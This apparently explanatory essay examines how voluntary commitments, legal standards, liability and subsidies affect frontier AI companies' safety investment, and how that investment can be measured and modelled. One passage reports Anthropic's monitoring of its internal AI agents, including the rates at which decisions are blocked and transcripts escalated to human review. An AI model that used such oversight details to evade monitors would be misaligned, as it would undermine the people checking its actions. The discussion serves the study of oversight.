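# Voluntary Commitments, Legal Standards and Liability: What Makes AI Companies Invest in Safety

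## What are the choices, and what would make one better?

Private companies build the most capable AI systems and make most of the decisions about how safe those systems are. Before a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a new model, its staff may test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, train it to refuse such requests, set up software to monitor how customers use it, and protect it from theft. These are examples of safety work, which is the research, testing, safeguards, monitoring and security meant to prevent harm from AI systems. Safety work uses the same engineers and computers as the work that makes models more capable. The few companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability are called frontier developers.

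Governments that want more safety work from frontier developers have four options. They can accept a voluntary commitment, a public promise about safety that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. They can set a legal standard, a duty defined in advance with a penalty for breach even if no harm follows. They can rely on liability, under which a court decides after harm occurs whether the company must compensate the people harmed. Or they can take direct action by doing the safety work themselves, paying for it, or setting how much of it a company must do.

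The United States currently relies on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Under deadlines announced in December, each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by the end of January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

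### One decision, four approaches

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and could release it on Monday, but its safety team wants another month of testing. The month would cost the company $100 million in salaries, computing and delayed sales. Without the extra testing, there is a 2% chance that the model causes a disaster that does $30 billion of damage to other people. With it, the chance falls to 1%. (All these figures are invented.) The extra month would therefore reduce the expected harm to other people by $300 million. The developer would lose $4 billion in a disaster, mostly from customers leaving, so the month would reduce its own expected losses by only $40 million, which is $60 million less than the testing costs.

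A voluntary commitment gives the developer more to lose by skipping the month of testing. If it promised last year to run these tests on every new model, it can still release on Monday without fear of legal action, but customers, staff, journalists and officials may hold the broken promise against it. The company will run the tests if it values that loss at more than $60 million, an estimate that depends heavily on whether it thinks anyone will find out.

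Under a legal standard, the developer may not release the model until it has tested for certain dangers, which takes a month in this example. The developer has to consider the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A $100 million fine with a 50% chance of detection is an expected loss of $50 million, which is not quite enough to make the developer test, but a $200 million fine would be. The penalty applies even if nobody has been harmed, and the size of the fine matters much less if the regulator can also block the release.

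Under liability, nothing happens to the developer on Monday, but if disaster strikes later, the victims sue, and the developer expects to pay some share of the $30 billion. Testing becomes cheaper once that expected share passes 20%. Under American law, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), victims would usually have to show negligence, meaning that the company fell below the standard of care, which is the level of precaution a court expects of a reasonable company. The month of testing would make a disaster less likely and give the company a better defence if one happened anyway.

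The government could act directly in several ways. It could have its own testers run the tests, which would save the developer money but not necessarily time. It could pay the developer $60 million or more on condition that it tests. Or it could require a fixed amount of testing, such as thirty days for every new model or a set share of research compute (the computing power a company uses for research and development rather than for serving customers). This last option is close to a legal standard, except that the government decides how much testing is enough, whereas an ordinary standard specifies the danger and leaves the developer to work out the testing.

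### Real measures are mixtures

Few actual measures fit one of these descriptions cleanly. California's SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which is a written plan for testing their models for dangerous abilities and responding to any they find. The company chooses what goes into the plan, as it would with a promise, but the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as other rules built around voluntary frameworks. An obvious weakness is that a company that can be fined for breaking its plan has a reason to write one that is hard to break.

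Promises can also affect liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. So if most developers voluntarily take the extra month, one that skips it will be in a weaker position in court, even if it made no promise itself. Breaking a safety statute has a similar effect, so a legal standard can raise the expected cost of lawsuits as well as fines.

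Some measures are voluntary mainly on paper, because companies are under pressure to cooperate. A 2026 executive order set up government review of some frontier models before their wide release, and BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) stresses how heavily that review depends on companies choosing to take part. But on 12 June 2026 the government also took export-control action over Anthropic's latest models. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), published the following month, describes an industry under significant pressure to cooperate and anxious to keep the government happy.

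### Four questions to ask of any approach

Since the labels are a poor guide, it makes more sense to judge each approach by its results:

- How much additional safety work does it produce?
- Is that the work that reduces risk?
- Does the work survive competition?
- What does it cost, and who bears the cost?

Additional safety work is work that a company would not have done without the measure. If a developer had already planned a month of testing, a law requiring that month would add nothing, however strictly officials enforced it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, proves that in a simple market, leaving catastrophic risks aside, a legal minimum at or below what firms already invest does not change their investment. There is no agreed unit for the amount of safety work, though it could be measured in money, staff or weeks of testing. Anthropic's *Measurements for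 understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how companies divide up their computing power.

Competitive pressure can make an otherwise effective approach fail. Suppose a rival announces that it will launch next week. The month of testing would now cost the developer $250 million because customers would switch, and the shortfall grows from $60 million to $210 million. Breaking a promise would cost the developer $80 million in lost reputation, which is more than the old shortfall but far less than the new one. Liability would now work only if the developer expected to pay at least 70% of the damage. A legal standard that also covers the rival may prevent the extra cost, because the rival has to wait too. It loses that advantage if the rival operates where the law doesn't apply.

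More safety work is not always worth the cost. The first month of testing is easily worth $100 million. A second month would cost roughly the same, but if it cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save other people just $30 million. The costs also include the regulator's staff and whatever the public loses by getting a useful product late. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford cites American environmental review as a warning. Full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years, and they have held up the clean-energy projects that environmental law should favour.

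### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

If developers do more testing after a government adopts one of these approaches, the government's action may not be the cause. Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen companies agreed to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. California enacted SB 53 more than a year after that. Its legislature acknowledged in the text of the law that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice, and argued more narrowly that not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient. Attributing all of today's published frameworks to the law would therefore credit it with documents that existed before it was enacted.

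Company practice may also shape the law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state bills with international rules, found that the most demanding American state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed. If lawmakers copy what companies already do, companies will comply with the law even if it hasn't changed their behaviour.

The error can also go the other way. A company that expects a law may start work early, so the "before" figure already includes part of the law's effect. Wildeford thinks voluntary commitments get some of their force this way, from an implicit threat that government will act if companies backslide.

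Companies also usually face several pressures at once. Anthropic reports "considerable overlap" among the voluntary frameworks it follows, so it is hard to attribute a given piece of its testing to any one of them. By Duball's account, the September 2026 pledge followed a series of AI cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI was already facing a class action over one of them, the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face. If OpenAI does more testing in 2027, the pledge, the incident, the lawsuit and California's law will all be plausible causes.

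A comparison group helps to estimate how much a law changes safety investment. Suppose a law covers only developers above a certain revenue. After it takes effect, a covered company goes from four weeks of testing per model to eight, while a similar company below the threshold goes from four to seven. The better estimate of the law's effect is one week rather than four, because something else probably accounts for the other three. That estimate is too low if the smaller company was imitating the larger one or preparing to cross the threshold. There are also so few frontier developers that a decision at one company can dominate the result. Internal records of why a company acted would be stronger evidence, as would developers starting to do something that none of them did before a law required it.

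### More paperwork, same risk

Frameworks, risk reports and audit contracts are attractive measures of safety work because they are easy to count. Risk is much harder to observe, and it may not fall as their number grows. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and rated the risk from its models as very low. It later discovered that its filters against biological-weapons content had been off for 133 million chats on platforms where contractors converse with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company admitted that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and raised the February rating to low, though it thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that the same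 report's argument about AI systems doing AI research did not adequately support its conclusion.

The report was still worth publishing. METR could criticise the reasoning only because Anthropic had written it down, and the correction is public too. But anyone who only counted published documents would have considered February 2026 a success. The White House timetable could lead to the same kind of error, because a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor and, as Stan points out, the auditor has no deadline for finishing.

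Companies can also have bad reasons for producing less paperwork. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence liability may lead companies to reduce their legal exposure instead of the danger, for example by not investigating or documenting a risk because the record could later help a plaintiff. Better signs of real safety work are a release that a company delayed or altered because of a test result, or safeguards that outside testers find harder to break than last year's.

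### Promises or penalties

The case for promises rests largely on expertise. Model Republic, though critical of how companies have behaved since, grants that there was a reasonable case for letting them lead, because they understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep up. Wildeford adds that rules written in advance for poorly understood harms are easy to get wrong, and that a voluntary trial shows whether a practice is workable before it becomes compulsory. Airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations, and those practices later became the basis of federal regulation. Promises are also quick to revise. If the developer's engineers realise they should spend the month of testing on a different danger, they can switch at once, while a statute may require the old tests for years. An essay in City Journal argues on broader political grounds that self-regulation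 "offers the best prospect for sensible measures". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the September pledge as a positive step in many ways but notes that questions remain.

Advocates of penalties can accept nearly all of this. Their objection is about the missing $60 million. Expertise helps a developer choose which tests to run but gives it no commercial reason to wait for the results. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* attributes the weakening of voluntary policies to a coordination problem rather than a lack of goodwill, and calls for outside standards, independent audits and an authority that can block a release. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, cites Anthropic's explanation that it dropped a guarantee about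 new models because "unilateral commitments" made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, telling NPR that the "only way" to reduce AI's harms to Americans is through robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as how much breaking a promise hurts a company and how often a regulator would require the wrong work. The two camps' eventual goals are closer than their slogans suggest. Thomas wants the industry to write its own rules, but he wants them to be binding and overseen by government. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists making AI safety "a universal practice backstopped by law" among the company's aims. Wildeford sees promises as a stage on the way to regulation, but is unsure whether there is time for the usual sequence.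 Aviation had decades to turn custom into law and could learn from each crash, whereas the worst AI accidents might leave nobody able to write the next rule.

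## How much safety work do AI companies do?

Nobody outside the companies knows how much safety work they do, which makes it hard to tell whether any government measure has added to it. The evidence is partial. Anthropic has disclosed how much computing power it used for safety in one week, OpenAI once promised to devote a fixed amount to safety, and outsiders have counted publications, estimated staff numbers and graded company practices. These measures sometimes conflict. Anthropic gets the highest grade from one expert panel, but by one count safety makes up a falling share of its publications.

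### Anthropic's 6%

The most direct measure available is the share of research compute that goes to safety. In September 2026, Anthropic published a figure of about 6% for the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research compute excludes the computing that serves customers, so safety research takes a smaller share of Anthropic's total compute. If serving customers used half of the total, for example, that share would be about 3%.

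Anthropic also gave a figure of 12%, which two accounts explain differently. Park's Korean summary of the disclosure, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), says it is safety's share of the computing used for AI-led research. EconoTimes says it is AI-led research's share of all research computing. Park's reading seems more likely because that account is fuller and treats both percentages as measures of the same thing. Research counts as "AI-led" when Anthropic's model, Claude, does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). If Park is right, safety's share of Claude-led research is twice its share of research overall, perhaps because safety researchers hand more of their work to Claude.

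The 6% probably understates Anthropic's safety effort. According to IT之家, the company points out that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model. Ten people could spend a month reading transcripts of a model's behaviour and use hardly any computing, while a single training run can occupy thousands of chips. One week is also a short sample. If Anthropic had started a large training run on 14 July, safety's share would have dropped even if safety researchers kept all their chips. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together.

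Safety work also includes monitoring, which Anthropic reported on separately. AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, now do much of the company's internal work. About 30,000 of them were active at once on its busiest platform in August. Monitoring software examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. These numbers don't measure how much misbehaviour the monitoring misses. Park notes that outsiders would need to know how often the monitors catch known failures, and would have to test the system with their own attacks.

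Computing has an advantage over other measures because outsiders can check it. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). According to Park, an outsider verifying the 6% would need Anthropic's definitions of its categories and would have to rerun the sorting software on a random sample of the work. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have.

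### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI made a commitment that sounded much larger. It announced a "Superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised this work 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over the next four years.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it. Leike complained publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it never came close to receiving 20%. OpenAI had not made clear how it would spread the compute over the four years. The period runs until July 2027, so the company could still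 deliver most of the compute at the end, although the team that was supposed to use it no longer exists.

Even if OpenAI had delivered everything, the promise would have been smaller than it sounded. It covered 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, and a fixed amount becomes a smaller share as the company grows. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing at the time, set aside 20 of them for safety for four years, and tripled its total every year. (These figures are invented.)

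| Year | Total compute | Reserved for safety | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% |

Over the whole period, safety would get 80 of 4,000 units, or 2%. On a less generous reading, the promise was for 20 units in total over the four years. At five units a year, safety's share would fall from 5% in the first year to 0.2% in the fourth. A promise of 20% of each year's compute would have given safety 540 units in the fourth year alone.

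OpenAI has in fact grown fast enough for this to matter. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier, so its supply was growing faster than the world's.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training and said that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is unrelated to the company's earlier 20% pledge. With that overhead, 100 units of computing would become 120, and monitoring would take 17% of the total. If OpenAI monitored only a quarter of its computing this way, the share would be about 5%. Either share would be a lot of safety work, but it would go to ongoing monitoring, so neither is comparable with Anthropic's 6% for research.

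OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before Anthropic's disclosure, describes how much its researchers use coding agents, how much code they write and how many experiments they run. These figures measure the pace of research but don't show how OpenAI divides it between safety and capability. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a safety share either.

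In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) list the distribution of compute and the number of researchers among the measures that companies could track relatively easily, so difficulty is a weak excuse for not publishing them. Commercial secrecy is a better reason. To address it, they suggest that companies could report sensitive figures to government in confidence, and government could perhaps publish totals for the whole industry.

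### Counting publications

Published research is much easier to count. In January 2026, Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, going back to 2016, and 86 from Anthropic's, going back to 2021. Finke also collected 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index of publications, which starts in 2023. Finke then used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a publication as safety research if the probability that it was about safety was above 50%, and fitted a trend to each company's results.

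OpenAI's safety share was rising and Google DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly. Anthropic's was clearly falling, which surprised Finke most. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023, and that people who judged it only on current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

That conclusion is less certain than the trend line suggests because the count left out Anthropic's separate alignment site, where the company publishes many of its safety posts. The missing work includes research on detecting lies and a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI. If Anthropic moved more of its safety posts to that site over time, the count would show a decline that didn't happen. Finke also acknowledges that Anthropic's product teams may simply have started posting more.

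A bigger problem is that companies seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors could use it. If a company has ten safety projects and ninety capability projects, and publishes eight of each, half of its publications are about safety but only a tenth of its projects are. Google DeepMind's figures have a distortion in the other direction, because it publishes much scientific work that has little to do with frontier models. Safety is therefore a smaller share of its publications than it would be if the count covered only language-model research.

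The count also gives a short blog post the same weight as a project that occupied twenty people for a year. Finke suggests counting research papers instead and weighting them by number of authors, which would help with this problem but would still miss unpublished work. Publication counts are therefore a poor measure of how a company divides its effort, but a better one of how much safety research it makes public.

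### Counting people

A headcount can include people whose work never becomes public. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing at AI companies and suggested that the people focused on safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". A large airliner holds perhaps 300 to 400 passengers. Olson likens the investment in safety roles to a rounding error in the money going into more powerful systems.

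An estimate like this depends on who counts as a safety employee. An engineer who protects a model from theft does safety work under the definition used here, but may belong to an ordinary security team. A product engineer may work on safeguards only one day a week. The estimate depends just as much on the comparison group. A company with 200 safety staff, 1,000 researchers and 5,000 employees (also invented figures) could describe its safety staff as equal to 20% of its research staff or as 4% of its workforce.

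Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI does more of the research. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether AI tools help safety teams as much as other teams. They think safety research may be harder to speed up, because improvements in safety are harder to measure than improvements in capability. If a company had equal numbers of safety and capability researchers, and AI doubled the safety researchers' output but tripled the capability researchers' output, safety's share of the output would fall from 50% to 40% while its share of the headcount stayed at 50%.

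For this reason, Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together. If a company moved computing power from safety to other teams but kept the same number of safety staff, headcount alone would not show the cut.

### Grading what companies do

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their practices. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and whether companies have made promises to governments. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their scores.

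| Company | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Mistral | F | not graded | F |

The "existential safety" column is the most relevant to this section. It covers a company's strategy for controlling highly advanced AI, its internal monitoring, its technical safety research and its support for safety research elsewhere. Grades were lowest in this column. The panel found some constructive attempts but judged them "entirely inadequate".

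A company's overall grade doesn't show how much safety work it does. Technical safety research is only one of the 37 indicators, so a company could double its safety research budget and see little change in its grade. A company can also gain credit for answering the institute's survey or endorsing a public statement on superintelligence, neither of which directly prevents harm. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C doesn't necessarily mean it cut its safety work, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use in this edition.

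Some low grades may partly reflect a lack of information. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, while the other four companies did not. Still, the index is good at identifying companies that seem to do very little. It found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, for example, and no published safety framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. The difference between those companies and the top three is probably real, though a gap as small as C to C+ may not be.

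### When safety work also improves capability

Every share in this section depends on what counts as safety work, and a lot of research improves both safety and capability. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to do something harmful by mistake and also makes it a better product. Automated research raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", so the computing power it uses to build one could count as either safety or capability work.

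Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute. It uses 4 on work that improves only safety, 10 on work that improves both safety and capability, and 86 on work that improves only capability. The company could truthfully report a safety share of 4% or 14%, or 9% if it splits the mixed work evenly. If it reported 4% one year and 14% the next, its safety work would appear to have more than tripled even though only the definition had changed.

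Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose counting any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Under this rule, the figure for the company in the example would be 4%. They want to slow AI progress by limiting the computing that goes into it, and a looser rule would let companies relabel capability research as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, have the same purpose and would also rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. They say the boundaries are too fuzzy for any definition to identify exactly which activities improve capabilities.

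This strictness makes sense for a limit on capability research, but it would be a harsh way to judge how much a company cares about safety, because it excludes work that makes a product safer in a way customers also like. Companies that want credit for their safety work will prefer the looser rule, as will those that have to meet a legal minimum for safety spending. Neither rule gives the true share of safety work, because mixed work doesn't clearly belong in either category. Outsiders can at most ask that all companies use the same rule and keep it from year to year.

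People who agree on what counts as safety work can still disagree about which total to measure it against. Dean and Larsen describe a hypothetical company disclosure in which 64% of all computing goes to capability research, 4% to other research and 4% to the classifiers that check for misuse. The rest is used to serve customers or sits idle. If all of the other research were about safety, the company could say that safety takes 4% of its computing, 6% of its research computing, or 8% of its computing with the classifiers included. But some of that research might be ordinary product development, which would make all three figures too high.

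Auditors could settle some of these disputes by examining individual projects. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe about thirty projects from outside capability research, picked at random, with larger projects more likely to be included, so that readers can judge whether the company has labelled them fairly. They estimate that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat. That may be accurate enough to verify a large cut in capability research. But if the 6% refers to all computing, the margin of error would be at least as large as all the computing Anthropic reported for safety.

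## Why might a company do less safety work than society needs?

We could measure a company's safety work accurately and still not know whether it does enough. An economist would judge that by comparing the cost of a little more work with all the losses it would prevent, whoever would bear them. A company counts only the losses it would bear itself. The developer deciding whether to test its model for another month would lose money by testing, even though the extra month would spare other people $300 million in expected harm.

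Economists call the $300 million an externality, an effect of a decision on people who have no say in it. Even a careful, well-informed company can skip the testing if it knows that most of the victims would be strangers and expects not to compensate them.

### Benefits that leak to others

A company may also do too little safety work because some of the benefit goes to other companies that did not pay for it, which is called a spillover. Suppose one of five frontier developers could spend $10 million to find a better way to stop models from helping with weapons, and the method would save each of the five $4 million in expected losses. (These figures are invented, as are those in the other examples below.) The method is worth $20 million to the industry but only $4 million to the developer that pays for it. The developer could try to sell it, but rivals may not buy a method before seeing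 how it works, and afterwards they may not need to. It could also keep the method secret, but that would leave the other four developers' models as dangerous as before.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may hold back a product so that it can learn from its rivals' experiments. The paper also finds that the advantage of being first can lead firms to release too early, which is more likely when their technologies are similar.

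Sharing a safety finding can help a rival compete. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and began helping the software's defenders fix them. A warning like this benefits many people who never paid for the testing, but it can also give rivals a clue about how advanced the developer's models are. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, analyses a developer deciding whether to give such a warning while a rival watches. In this analysis, developers with the most valuable leads withhold their findings more often because they lose the most if the rival speeds up. Ding notes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed a rival's plans.

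### An AI provider and its business customers

Some safety work does pay for itself, and Tsoy has worked out how much of it a market would produce. In this model, one provider trains an AI system and several competing firms use it in their businesses. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with a chatbot for customers. The chatbot saves them money, but it may give someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and then the agency's reputation suffers. Events happen in four stages:

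1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm negotiates separately with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for consumers.

The customer firms bear all the costs of accidents, through lost reputation or penalties from regulators, so the provider gains from safety work only because these firms will pay more for a safer model.

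Tsoy measures safety work by the number of training examples that teach the model to behave safely. A firm keeps adding examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. The total it aims for is

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where

- k is the number of safety examples behind the firm's model, including the provider's, which count for less because they are less relevant to the firm's business;
- b is the accident penalty, or how much a lack of safety training adds to the firm's cost per sale;
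- A is how much the firm's profit falls when its cost per sale rises, which is more in a bigger market;
- λ is the cost of one more example;
- β is how quickly accidents fall as examples accumulate. If β is 1, twice as many examples means half as many of the accidents that training can prevent.

With k examples, a firm loses bA/k^β to preventable accidents and pays λk for the examples. More examples reduce the first cost and increase the second, and the formula gives the k that minimizes their sum.

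When β is 1, k is the square root of bA/λ, so doubling the accident penalty raises k by about 41%. A subsidy that halves the cost of examples raises k by the same amount, but different people pay. Suppose a firm gets no help from the provider and starts with 100,000 examples at $10 each.

| | At the start | Accident penalty doubles | Government pays half the cost of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | 100,000 | 141,000 | 141,000 |
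| Firm's spending on examples | $1.00 million | $1.41 million | $0.71 million |
| Government's spending on examples | $0 | $0 | $0.71 million |
| Firm's accident costs | $1.00 million | $1.41 million | $0.71 million |
| Firm's total costs | $2.00 million | $2.83 million | $1.41 million |

The higher penalty and the subsidy both reduce preventable accidents by 29%. The penalty leaves the firm $830,000 worse off, while the subsidy leaves it $590,000 better off, so its lobbyists would probably prefer the subsidy.

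The 41% increase in training examples depends on β, which measures how quickly accidents fall as examples are added. If β is 0.5, accidents fall more slowly, and a company facing double the penalty uses 59% more examples but has only 21% fewer accidents. A large increase in safety work can therefore be a sign that the work isn't very effective.

Under the same formula, a firm collects fewer examples when outsiders bear more of the harm. With β at 1, a firm that expects to bear a quarter of the harm from its accidents will collect half as many examples as one that expects to bear all of it.

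### Why the provider may do too little

A model provider's safety training benefits every firm that uses the model, while a firm's own training benefits only that firm. It therefore makes sense for the provider to do much of the training, but it doesn't receive the full benefit. Suppose an improvement would cost the provider $1.2 million and save ten firms $200,000 each, or $2 million in total. If the provider can recover only half of that through higher fees, it gets back $1 million, so it doesn't make the improvement.

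The ten firms would together pay another $200,000 for the improvement, but each negotiates alone, and only after the provider has spent the money. By then, a firm has no reason to compensate the provider for its costs. Tsoy finds that the provider invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by usage, because usage fees discourage firms from using the model and leave less profit to share.

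Competition has a different effect on the customer firms. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. The firm gains but the industry as a whole does not, because the sales only move from one member to another. Competing firms therefore do more safety work than they would if they were maximising their joint profit. With β at 1 and moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas give 15% more safety work with two firms and 53% more with five.

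Each firm would still do about 17% less safety work in the five-firm case than in the two-firm case, because it sells less and has less to gain from lowering its costs. The five firms do more than would be best for the industry, but slightly less than would be best for businesses and consumers together, even before counting any direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

### Which rules add safety work in this market

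If the legal minimum for the finished product's safety is above the level that firms would choose anyway, they have to do more safety work, and the provider of the AI system may do more too. If the minimum is too strict, firms may stop using the system.

Requiring a provider to do a minimum amount of safety work may not make the finished products safer, because firms can respond by doing less themselves. Suppose each firm wants a total of 100,000 examples and the provider's training is worth 40,000 of them, so each firm adds 60,000. If a new law makes the provider raise its contribution to 70,000, each firm adds only 30,000 and the total stays at 100,000. The law saves the firms money, and one provider doing the work for everyone may be cheaper than each firm doing its own. But the finished products won't be any safer until the provider's contribution passes 100,000. A regulator that looked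 only at the provider would therefore overestimate the law's effect on safety.

Similar shifts happen with other measures. While firms are still adding their own training, a higher accident penalty makes them add more but doesn't change what the provider does. A subsidy to the firms can reduce the provider's work, because the firms will pay the provider less for work they can now do more cheaply themselves. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, since the provider charges the firms for the added risk.

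Tsoy states that the model does not cover catastrophic risks. It suits frequent, fairly small accidents, such as rude or unqualified answers, which decline smoothly as a company collects more data. It assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that catch every breach and fines large enough to deter breaches. It also assumes that the firms are alike and that the AI system doesn't drive any of them out of business. Finally, it assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI system less useful or delays its release, which leaves out the main reason a company in a hurry would skip that training.

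### A race to be first

That reason is central to a much older model, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

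For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a less capable and less safe team, with a capability of 1.2, a safety level of 0.4 and a score of 0.8. The world then faces a 60% chance of disaster.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes the disaster. The value it places on a rival's success depends on what they call enmity. If enmity is 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if it is 1, the rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given the other teams' choices.

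The chance of disaster then depends on the number of teams and what they know. These are the results when enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous because a team's own precautions matter only if it wins. When two teams know nothing about their capabilities, each has a 50% chance of winning, so a team that cuts corners has a good chance of causing a disaster itself. With five teams, each has a 20% chance of winning, so cutting corners adds less danger but improves a team's chance of winning by just as much.

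Knowledge about capability also increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak will cut corners to make up for it. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so close races are more dangerous. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 over the next team means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more allows total safety.

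Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. With five teams and public capabilities, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 67% to 45%. Adding teams can raise or lower the risk. It can lower it when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1%.

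### Is it better not to know?

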